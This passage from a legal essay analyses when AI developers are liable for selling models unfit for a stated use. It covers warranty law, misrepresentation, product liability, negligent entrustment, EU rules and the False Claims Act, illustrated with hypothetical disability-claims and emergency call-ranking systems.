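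Trials before purchase can weaken the warranty too. Under section 2-316 of the Code, a buyer that examines the goods as fully as it wants, or refuses the seller's demand to examine them, gets no implied warranty against defects that an examination ought to have revealed. A developer that offers the agency a proper trial therefore improves its legal position. That seems fair, because the trial gives the agency the chance to learn much of what the developer knows.

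### Ordinary purposes and explicit promises

Merchants also promise, under section 2-314, that their goods are merchantable, which mainly means fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods. The official comment to section 2-315 uses shoes to explain how a particular purpose differs from an ordinary one. People generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer chose a pair for climbing mountains. A general-purpose model has many ordinary purposes. One that drafts letters and summarises meetings competently is probably merchantable, even if it should not decide benefit claims alone, so the warranty of merchantability is unlikely to help the agency.

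Under section 2-313, a seller creates an express warranty when something it states or shows, such as a fact, a description or a sample, becomes part of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty", but opinions and sales talk don't count. Calling a model the smartest on the market is sales talk, but a developer that tells the agency that the model wrongly denies fewer than one claim in a thousand has made a promise the agency can check.

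An express warranty covers only what the seller asserted. If a developer advertises that its model scored 97% on a medical exam, and it did, the developer has kept its word even if the model can't read handwritten records. A buyer with some bargaining power can ask for promises more specific to its intended use. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) suggests that performance warranties may cover a system's capabilities, limitations and risks, and that vendors should promise not to materially reduce functions when they update it. A warranty that the developer's list of known limitations is complete is also valuable to the buyer, because the two sides no longer have to argue about what the developer had reason to know.

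### Whether a hosted model counts as goods

These warranties apply only to "goods", which the Code defines roughly as movable things. Most customers send text to a model over the internet and get text back, without ever receiving the model itself.

In *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software is a good. The case concerned a document system that came with hardware, technical staff and training, so the sale did include physical things. Many courts have followed the decision, but not consistently. In *Installation Failure*, Gottlieb (2015) blames the "predominant purpose" test, which applies the Code to a contract that mixes goods and services only if the contract is mainly for goods. Gottlieb argues that judges designed the test for simpler products and that it has left the status of software uncertain.

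The ruling most relevant to hosted models is probably *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin. Marquette used Kuali's hosted software to apply for a federal grant. A bug counted some entries twice, which pushed the budget over the $3,750,000 maximum. The university lost the grant and sued for nearly $4.5 million. The judge accepted that the underlying software was a good, but he concluded that the contract was mainly for services and that the Code did not apply, because Marquette could have had the software essentially free and was paying Kuali more than $37,000 a year to host and maintain it.

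That reasoning fits a cloud company hosting an open-weight model very well, since anyone can download the model and the customer is paying for the servers. It fits a closed model less well, because nobody can get the weights for free and customers pay mostly for what the model can do. But the judge also noted that Kuali never transferred anything to Marquette, which is also true of a developer that sells access to a closed model. A court would probably call this a service as well, but neither side should rely on that outcome.

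Other courts have been more willing to apply the Code. In *Amenity Analytics, Inc. v Magnifi, LLC* (January 2026), a customer refused to pay for software it described as completely nonfunctional for its purpose. Justice Frank, a New York trial judge, treated the licence as a sale of goods, as both parties agreed courts had done, and left open whether the contract's disclaimer of warranties was valid. The Code can also defeat a customer's claim. Brown and Martini (2013), in *Know Thy Product*, describe a Connecticut case in which a dermatology practice complained that its software did not work as advertised. The appeals court held that software licences were goods, and the practice lost because it had not given the seller the notice that the Code requires before a lawsuit. Public buyers can avoid some of this uncertainty by stating in the contract which body of law applies, as the National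 Academies recommend in guidance on transit agencies' technology contracts.

If the contract is for services, the developer usually promises reasonable care, not a particular result. The agency would then have to prove that the developer was careless, for instance by running 100 cases when the use plainly needed 3,000. English law seems to be moving towards this standard. SCL's *The return of the great SaaS debate* reports a ruling that a time-limited licence of hosted software is not a sale of goods under the UK's rules on commercial agents, and predicts that courts will take that view more generally. Lim (2022), in *B2B Artificial Intelligence Transactions*, also thinks that AI software is unlikely to count as goods in England. Because customers often choose some of the data themselves, he would ask who controlled each stage of building the system and whether that party used reasonable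 care and skill.

Calling a model a service doesn't settle every kind of legal claim. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a suit against Character.AI over the death of a fourteen-year-old user. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. The court rejected its motion to dismiss in May 2025.

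### Disclaimers and capped remedies

Even if a model counts as goods, the developer can easily avoid giving the implied warranties. Under section 2-316, it can exclude the warranty of fitness with a conspicuous written statement, which is why so many contracts contain a paragraph in capital letters. A written exclusion of the warranty of merchantability must also be conspicuous, and it must mention the word "merchantability". Vendors include these paragraphs even when they doubt that the Code applies. UC Berkeley describes this practice in licences for electronic library materials, where both vendors and libraries assume that the Code might apply.

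Section 2-719 lets the seller limit what the buyer can recover. A contract can, for example, replace damages with a refund and exclude consequential damages, which are losses that follow from the failure, such as lost profits. If the agreed remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer gets the Code's ordinary remedies back. A court can also refuse to enforce an exclusion of consequential damages that is unconscionable, but it will rarely find that an exclusion between two businesses is. Marquette's contract limited its warranty remedy to ending the contract and getting back prepaid fees. Marquette's negligence claim failed as well, because the contract excluded consequential damages under any legal theory.

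Terms for AI products disclaim more than those for older software. EM Law (2026) lists clauses now common in the UK, in which suppliers decline to promise that the model meets the customer's requirements, has been trained for the customer's purpose, or produces accurate output. The customer accepts sole responsibility for checking everything. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* criticizes the contrast between such disclaimers and the marketing, and would require developers to give warranties of accuracy, safety and reliability. A developer can't sensibly promise accuracy for uses that nobody has thought of yet, but it could for a use that it has tested and is actively selling.

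The checking clause is particularly odd in the disability case. The agency wants a model so that no one has to read the files, and the developer knows this. Neither side intends the agency to verify every decision, even if the contract requires it. An American court might well enforce the clause anyway, on the view that a large agency can be expected to read the contracts it signs.

An English court would have more room to intervene. If a sale falls under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, the fitness term favours the buyer more than the American one does. Once the buyer has made its purpose known, the seller has to show that the buyer didn't rely on the seller's skill, or did so unreasonably. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business exclude that term against another business only if the exclusion is reasonable, and applies a similar test to other clauses in a supplier's standard terms.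 EM Law advises suppliers to name specific limitations, since a customer that has acknowledged one may be unable to sue over it, while a general statement that output may be wrong is easier to challenge. Lim argues that courts could find exclusions in AI contracts unreasonable on the whole.

Consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and the seller can't contract out of this. The act covers someone who pays for a health chatbot at home, but not hospitals or counties, which buy most of the systems that make high-stakes decisions about other people.

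### False claims, half-truths and silence

A disclaimer in the contract protects a developer much less when it promised a lot in the sales meeting than when it promised little. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a general disclaimer can't cancel an express warranty that it contradicts. But many contracts state that the written document is the whole agreement, and such a clause may prevent the buyer from basing a warranty claim on what was said in the sales meeting. The clause is less likely to stop a fraud claim, although some states will enforce a sophisticated buyer's specific promise that it did not rely on the statement in question.

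CMS's *LLM let you down?* explains that a contract in England cannot exclude liability for fraud. The firm lists ways in which selling a language model could lead to a fraud claim, including playing down known limitations, telling half-truths to reassure a customer and recommending uses beyond the model's abilities. CMS doesn't think these claims are easy, because customers will seldom find a statement that the seller knew to be false. It expects them to argue instead that the seller implied something false, but a recent claim of that kind over mortgage securities failed at trial. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer doesn't have to prove dishonesty. If a false statement led the customer to sign, the seller is liable unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. A developer without test results would struggle to prove this.

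A sales claim can mislead even if every word of it is accurate. Suppose the model made no wrongful denials in a demonstration on 100 disability claims, but made nine in the developer's 3,000-case test. If the developer's saleswoman tells the agency only the demonstration result, the agency will think the developer knows of no wrongful denials.

Complete silence is harder to challenge, because businesses negotiating with each other generally don't have to volunteer bad news. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, lists several exceptions. A seller must add whatever is needed to keep a partial statement from misleading. It must correct an earlier statement if it learns something that makes the statement untrue or misleading. It may also have to speak if it knows that the buyer is mistaken about a fact basic to the deal and would reasonably expect to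 be told. So if a developer reports a clean 500-case test in March and finds nine wrongful denials in May, it must correct the March result before the agency signs in June.

### Evolv and Pieces

Private buyers have brought few of these claims against AI companies so far. Regulators have done more, and they aren't bound by disclaimers in contracts they didn't sign.

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapons scanners, and its customers include more than 800 schools. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A scanner that stopped every child would detect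 every weapon, so a claim about detection means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting.

Evolv settled in 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations, on terms set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv must have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how its products perform, and it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. This option excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying or had bought 15 or more scanners. The order doesn't include a reason, but a school that has watched a scanner for a month has less need to rely on Evolv's marketing. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, supported the settlement but thought the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. The order still allows Evolv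 to sell a scanner that misses knives, provided the school knows about the flaw.

The agency has kept to this approach under the current administration. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about those capabilities. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, although independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). DLA Piper (2026) point out that the FTC's cases protect business customers as well as individuals.

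Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces' marketing promise to draft clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Pieces also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. When announcing a settlement with the company, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive to hospitals.

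The rule of three suggests that, if the rate is per summary, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support such a figure. It had produced enough to do this, having announced more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hospital would need to know how many of those a competent person had checked and which mistakes the company counted as severe.

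The settlement addresses both points. For five years, Pieces must define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain the calculation, or have an independent auditor support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). It must also disclose "known, or reasonably knowable" limitations, including risks to patients. The words "reasonably knowable" are useful because a company can't satisfy them by avoiding tests. The agreement included no civil penalty, though Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its rate, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

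### The disability agency, with and without a disclaimer

The developer in the disability example knows that its model wrongly denied nine claims in 3,000, three times the agency's limit. Federal contracts have their own warranty clause, so suppose the buyer is a state agency with the same claims and limit, and that a court treats the model as goods. The agency described the use and the limit in its request for bids. The developer recommended its model without disclosing the nine wrongful denials, and it charges $10 a claim, or $1 million a year.

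If the contract has no disclaimer, the agency has a strong case, because the developer knew the purpose from the request and knew that the agency was relying on its recommendation. The case remains strong even if the model is a great improvement on the agency's own examiners, who wrongly deny 2% of claims, because the agency asked for 0.1% and the developer sold the model for that purpose. Suppose the agency discovers the problem after a year and pays examiners $60 per claim to reread the roughly 60,000 denied claims. It can try to recover that $3.6 million, plus the difference between what the model was worth and what it would have been worth if it had met the limit.

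Suppose the contract excludes all implied warranties in capital letters, rules out consequential losses and caps everything else at a year's fees. The agency then loses its best claim, which is for breach of an implied warranty. If the developer put the 0.1% figure into the contract, the agency can still sue on that express promise, but it will recover at most $1 million. To get more, it would have to prove fraud, and a saleswoman's half-truth about the clean demonstration would help a great deal with that. If the developer said nothing about its tests, the agency would have to argue that the stated limit made the nine denials basic to the deal and obliged the developer to mention them. That argument is reasonable but far less certain than the warranty claim. In England the agency could also challenge the exclusion, and a developer that knew about the nine denials when it wrote the clause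 would find it hard to defend the clause as reasonable.

The claimants are poorly protected with or without the disclaimer. The agency put the harm of a wrongful denial at $60,000, so 300 a year cause $18 million in harm, very little of which falls on the agency. Section 2-318 extends a seller's warranties to some people outside the contract, but whom and what it covers depends on which of three versions a state chose. The narrowest covers only the buyer's household and guests, and only the broadest covers harm other than physical injury. A developer that expects to pay the agency at most a refund, and the claimants nothing, may reasonably decide that selling an unfit model is profitable.

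Judge Gibson described what looks like a duty to refuse when he wrote that the point of the fitness warranty is that "a seller should not supply a product which is not so suited". But Mobil's only penalty was to pay damages, and it owed them because Lewis had trusted it to know which oil he needed. Gibson also quoted a contracts treatise, which says that a buyer who keeps using goods it knows are unfit can't recover the extra losses this causes. If Mobil had told Lewis at the start that the oil lacked the additives his pumps needed, and he had ordered it anyway, warranty law would have left Mobil free to sell it to him.

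## When a warning is enough and when a supplier must hold back

If Mobil had warned Lewis and he had ordered the oil anyway, he would have risked only his own pumps, whereas a county that buys an unfit call-ranking product risks other people's lives. The man whose wife has collapsed has no contract with the county's suppliers, so he would have to sue them under tort law, which covers wrongs even between people who have no contract.

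He could claim negligence or strict product liability, which makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Both kinds of claim mainly cover death, injury and property damage. A disability claimant who loses $60,000 in benefits usually can't bring either claim for the lost money alone, so tort law does more for emergency callers than for people waiting for a benefits decision.

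### Warning someone who can act on it

Under section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a supplier that knows or has reason to know that a product is dangerous for its intended use must take reasonable care to warn users, unless it has reason to think they will see the danger themselves. A supplier that does this can normally sell the product. The rule makes sense for a chainsaw, because any useful chainsaw can cut a leg and the person holding it can act on the warning.

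The warning has to be specific. The law firm Torys, in *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, advises sellers in Canada to identify the inputs that may affect a product's performance and to state clearly how people should not use it. By that standard, "AI can make mistakes" is useless to the county. The developer should write that the model ranked one stroke in eight too low when the caller spoke Spanish, and that the county should not rely on the model for those calls.

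Suppliers don't have to warn professionals about dangers already well known in their trade. William Johnson, a certified air-conditioning technician, sued over lung damage from a gas that forms when a common refrigerant gets hot. The California Supreme Court ruled against him in Johnson v. American Standard (2008) because trained technicians knew or should have known about the gas, whether or not Johnson did. AI developers will probably raise this "sophisticated user" defence against hospitals and large agencies. It should work for well-known weaknesses, such as the tendency of language models to generate false information, but not for the one-in-eight figure, which only the developer has.

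The developer in the example sells to a software firm, which sells to the county, so the developer may want the firm to pass the warning on. In Webb v. Special Electric (2016), the same court allowed suppliers to do this on two conditions. The supplier must warn the intermediary or know that it is already aware of the danger, and must actually and reasonably rely on it to warn the people further down the supply chain. Special Electric had brokered sales of asbestos to a pipe manufacturer, and the court refused to overturn the jury's verdict against it. A developer that has read the software firm's brochure and found nothing in it about Spanish would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable.

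Drug makers can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor (the "learned intermediary") weighs the risks for each patient. They lose this protection when nobody weighs those risks. In Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had assessed the child, so a federal appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure the parents got a warning. A dispatcher who assesses every call is like the doctor, but if the rankings go straight into the ambulance queue, the county is more like the clinic, where no doctor assessed the patient.

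But a direct warning of the kind Wyeth owed would not help an emergency caller. A man whose wife has collapsed can't look for another emergency number the way parents warned of a risk at a clinic can ask for a different vaccine, and a recorded message about the model would only delay the ambulance.

### Whether a model is a component

The developer may argue that it sold only a component. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability limits the liability of suppliers whose parts other companies build into finished products. A supplier is liable if its part is defective and the defect causes the harm. If the part is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Without this limit, a company that makes valves would have to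 study every machine that uses its valves.

A model inside a call-ranking product looks like a component, so it isn't defective in itself merely because it ranks Spanish-language stroke calls badly, just as an ordinary valve isn't defective because it would burst in a submarine. This argument is weaker if the developer advertises the model for medical triage. The comparison is also imperfect because a valve maker loses control of a valve after selling it, while the developer of a hosted model can change the model at any time. An update could suddenly make a safe product unsafe.

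The most detailed ruling on AI and components is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A fourteen-year-old who used the Character.AI app died by suicide, and his mother sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had earlier developed a model called LaMDA. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

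Judge Anne Conway let the claim against Google as a component maker go ahead. The mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. Publishing similar technology would not have made Google a supplier. Judge Conway contrasted these allegations with an earlier case, in which the court had decided that designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn was not, on its own, substantial participation.

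The Restatement's official comment also protects suppliers that only give technical advice about their own part. A developer that answers the software firm's questions about its model is probably protected. It probably isn't if its engineers spend three months at the call centre, writing the instructions that define "urgent" and deciding which calls skip the dispatcher. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar result after a data breach at the hotel company Marriott. A judge found that Accenture, Marriott's IT provider, owed a duty of care directly to Marriott's customers, partly because it was so closely involved in running the compromised security systems.

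According to IAPP, a vendor is less likely to be liable if the customer substantially modified the software, and it may have a defence if the defect came from the customer's own specifications. (Government contractors have a related defence of their own.)

An unfortunate side effect of the component rule is that a developer can keep its protection by staying away from the call centre, even though its engineers are the people most likely to notice that something is going wrong with Spanish-language calls. The official comment to section 5 partly addresses this problem, because it leaves negligent entrustment law to govern the sale of a component to someone likely to use it dangerously.

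### When a warning does not protect the supplier

Negligent entrustment is the closest thing in tort law to a duty to refuse a particular customer. Under section 390 of the Second Restatement, a supplier can be liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely, because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use the product in an unreasonably dangerous way. The supplier may need to refuse even a recipient who fully understands the product.

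In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), a store clerk in Florida sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking all day. The man shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, and left her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court held that the store could be liable to her. The rifle worked as intended, and a warning label would not have protected Kitchen.

Besides cases like a drunk man buying a rifle, the official comment to section 390 covers people who lack the necessary training, or whose past conduct shows that they are likely to use the product dangerously. It could therefore apply to a county, even though a judge would hesitate to compare one with the drunk man. If the county has written that it will use the rankings to decide who waits, and that no dispatcher will check Spanish-language calls, the developer has reason to know of the danger.

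The doctrine has other limits. It applies to "chattels", or movable property, and a hosted model may not be one. Some courts apply it only to suppliers that keep some control over the thing, such as lenders, and not to sellers. That restriction should matter less for a hosted model, because the developer can end the county's access at any time.

A pending case will test the doctrine on a chatbot. Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University (Rinkerman 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). She alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack, and that OpenAI negligently entrusted the chatbot to him when it could have suspended or restricted his account. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no means of knowing his intentions and owed nobody a warning that would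 have stopped the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is much stronger when the user is one of hundreds of millions than when the customer is a county that has described its plans in a request for bids.

A developer can also be liable for aiding and abetting a customer's wrongdoing. Judge Conway explained in Garcia that this requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance, and that routine services open to everyone don't count. She let the claim proceed because the mother alleged that internal Google reports had revealed LaMDA's dangers and that Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. A developer would run a similar risk if it knew that the software firm's call-ranking product was dangerous and kept sending engineers to support it.

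Some designs are so unsafe that a warning doesn't excuse them. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic in Texas, tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel despite a label warning against it, and the tyre exploded. The tyre's maker could have used a stronger bead, the wire hoop that holds a tyre to the wheel. In Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the maker, agreeing with the Third Restatement that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. If the developer could cheaply send every Spanish-language call to a dispatcher, a letter about the weakness would not excuse not doing so. But this duty to fix the product is little help if nobody knows how to fix it.

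Under section 6(c) of the Third Restatement, a prescription drug or medical device is defective in design if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Few products fail this test, because a drug passes if even one group of patients benefits from it. Some state courts have rejected the test. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a related approach in Lance v. Wyeth (2014), a case about a diet pill that had been off the market since 1997. It held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

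A general-purpose model would always pass the section 6(c) test, since somebody can safely use it to summarise meetings. The test is more useful when applied to a single use. If no informed emergency service, with any realistic staffing, would let this model rank Spanish-language calls unchecked, the developer can't defend the sale by saying that it left the decision to an informed customer. No court has to extend section 6(c) in this way, but its reasoning applies well to single uses of a model.

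The most direct statement of a duty not to sell software comes from discrimination law. In 2019 a federal court in Connecticut let a case proceed against CoreLogic, whose product screened tenants for landlords, partly by their criminal records. CoreLogic argued that the landlords alone set the criteria. According to IAPP, the court stressed that the company had a duty not to sell a product that could cause a customer to break federal housing law, knowingly or not. But after a trial in 2023 the court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims because the landlord had made the decision. The 2019 ruling therefore only weakly supports a general duty.

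### How courts have treated AI so far

The product rules apply only if a court accepts that the AI system is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that, under the prevailing theory, software is not a product. In Garcia, Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not to the extent that they concerned ideas or expressions within the app. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

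If a model in a call centre ranks a call wrongly, the caller's lawyer would do better to challenge the system's design than the ranking itself, because the developer might argue that the ranking is only information. The lawyer could, for instance, challenge the decision to let the model rank calls in a language it handled badly.

Judge Conway also found that the defendants could owe the boy a duty under ordinary negligence law. By releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Florida law requires a defendant who creates such a risk "either to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken". A company that can do neither, it seems, can comply only by not releasing the product. But the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider the evidence.

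In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026) granted a petition to coordinate a group of similar California suits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that there are twelve suits and that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That number helps OpenAI if a court treats the case as one about warnings, but it suggests the warnings weren't working if the court sees a design that kept the conversation going after each one.

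Other rulings from 2026 have left the main question open. In April a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its suit against OpenAI (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but the ruling concerned a parallel case in state court and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. Google argued in May that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

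Plaintiffs may not need product liability to win. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though the court would not extend product liability to social media.

A California Supreme Court ruling on HIV drugs, however, may make negligence claims harder. Patients who had taken one Gilead drug claimed that the company had delayed a safer one to protect its profits, but they conceded that the drug they took was not defective. Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* that Gilead had no duty to bring out the alternative sooner. He worried that letting plaintiffs win without proving a defect would lead juries to second-guess complex business decisions. The court did not decide whether a drug maker could ever be liable for a drug that was not defective. Still,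 an injured caller in California would be wise to try to show that the call-ranking product was defective, as well as arguing that selling it to the county was unreasonable.

The most ambitious case seeks a court order to halt frontier development altogether, not just a particular use. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's ban on unfair business practices and alleges that the companies know they have no reliable method to control their systems. It quotes the companies' own statements, including Anthropic's disclosure to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

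No court has ruled on these allegations. As in the case for a duty to refuse, the companies allegedly know of a danger that no warning can fix. But an order on these terms would stop the companies from developing models even for call centres that could use them safely. A judge would probably find it easier to forbid one sale on evidence about one use.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write these rules into national law. Britain has left the EU and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which refers to "goods" and doesn't mention software.

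Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the developer's letter to the county would be a much weaker defence than in the United States. Contracts can't exclude this liability either.

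The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, unless the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that has tested its model on Spanish-language calls would therefore find it hard to withhold the result.

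The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not lost benefits on their own. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, but Kierans and colleagues report that it abandoned it in early 2025, so claims based on a developer's fault still depend mostly on national law.

### The standard of care

Scholars disagree about which standard courts should apply to AI developers. The main candidates are customary care (doing what others in the field do), reasonable care (doing what a sensible developer would do, whatever others do) and strict liability (paying for the harm regardless of the care taken).

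Suppose the county gets 80 stroke calls a year from Spanish speakers, and the model ranks ten of them too low. On average, one of those ten patients suffers a lasting disability that a faster ambulance would have prevented, and the harm comes to $2 million. Sending all Spanish-language calls to a dispatcher would cost $300,000 a year. Under customary care, a developer that skips this precaution isn't liable if its competitors skip it too. Under reasonable care, it is liable, because the precaution costs much less than the harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $2 million even if the precaution had cost $3 million.

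Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that courts should reserve customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, for work that requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and is vital to society. Choi thought AI development was not yet vital to society, so courts could impose strict liability for the time being without worrying much that society would get too little AI. That premise was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Choi argues that as AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts should move towards reasonable care where experts agree on baseline standards, and customary care where they don't.

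Kierans and colleagues prefer reasonable care. They also draw on nuclear power, where operators can be liable for harm third parties cause if security was inadequate. They would hold AI companies responsible for harm further down the supply chain, even when it comes from misuse.

Choi also discusses scholars who would compare the machine with a person. Mark Geistfeld, for example, has suggested that the maker of an autonomous vehicle should not be liable if the vehicle is at least twice as safe as human drivers. If the county's dispatchers used to rank 20 of the 80 calls too low, the model would have halved the errors and so would meet that standard exactly, but the patient with the disability would get no compensation from the developer.

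Reasonable care seems the best standard for a developer deciding whether a model is ready for a stated use, because it rewards the developer for running a test and acting on the result. Strict liability compensates more victims, but it doesn't require a developer to turn anyone away. If the county pays $5 million a year, the developer can pay $2 million in damages and still profit from the sale. Punitive damages, which add a punishment to the victim's compensation, could make the sale unprofitable. Rinkerman lists cases in which courts have awarded them against companies that intentionally sold a defectively designed product, or failed to do adequate safety studies despite knowing of an increased risk.

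### Facts that point towards refusal

A developer has the strongest legal reason to refuse when it knows that the model can't do the job, the people at risk haven't agreed to it, and no safeguard would catch the errors.

To know that the model can't do the job, the developer needs to know more than that all models make mistakes. It needs evidence about something close to the actual use, such as the one-in-eight result, and it needs to know that the county has many Spanish-speaking callers. Without knowing about the callers, it can hardly have reason to know that this customer will use the model dangerously.

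Apart from its moral weight, consent matters in law because a person who knows about a risk can often avoid it. Under Florida law, as Judge Conway explained, people who already knew the risks of a product can't blame their injuries on a missing warning. The county knows the risk, but signing a contract isn't enough for it to accept that risk on behalf of callers who don't know about it.

A working safeguard can make the sale reasonable again. If the county responds to the warning by sending Spanish-language calls to a dispatcher who has time to assess them, the developer has much less reason to refuse. A promise that "staff will monitor the system" is not enough if the county has one dispatcher at night and no plan to hire another. The developer should ask how many of the model's errors that dispatcher caught in a realistic trial.

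If the county has no answer and still wants the product, the developer could sell it and rely on its warning letter. But if someone died, the family's lawyer would use that letter to prove to the jury that the developer knew about the weakness, and the county's reply to prove that the developer also knew nobody would be checking.

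## Selling to government: false claims and known defects

A developer that sells the federal government a model it knows is unfit risks lawsuits from its own staff as well as from people the model injures. Under the False Claims Act, an engineer who saw the bad test results can sue the company on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Congress passed the act in 1863, after contractors sold the Union army defective supplies.

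Suppose the buyer in the disability example is again a federal agency, and the developer bills it monthly for the $1 million a year. The developer still has the test result of nine wrongful denials in 3,000 cases, three times the agency's 0.1% limit.

### How an invoice becomes a false claim

A "claim" under the act is a request for federal money, so the relevant claims here are the developer's twelve invoices, not the disability applications. The Department of Justice's *United States’ Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), filed against the Georgia Institute of Technology, quotes the full definition, which includes requests made to a grant recipient if the government supplies any part of the money. The act can therefore cover a supplier's invoices to a county that buys a call-ranking product with a federal grant.

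The claim must also be false or fraudulent. An invoice for work nobody did is false, but an invoice can also mislead by omission. Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016) concerned a teenager who died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents learned that most of the people who had treated her lacked proper licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular services and professions. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a supplier can be liable if its bill makes specific representations about what it provided, and those representations are misleading half-truths because the supplier did not disclose that it had broken an important requirement. Lawyers call this theory implied certification. It works better against an invoice for "8,333 claims decided to the contract standard" than against one for "model access, June".

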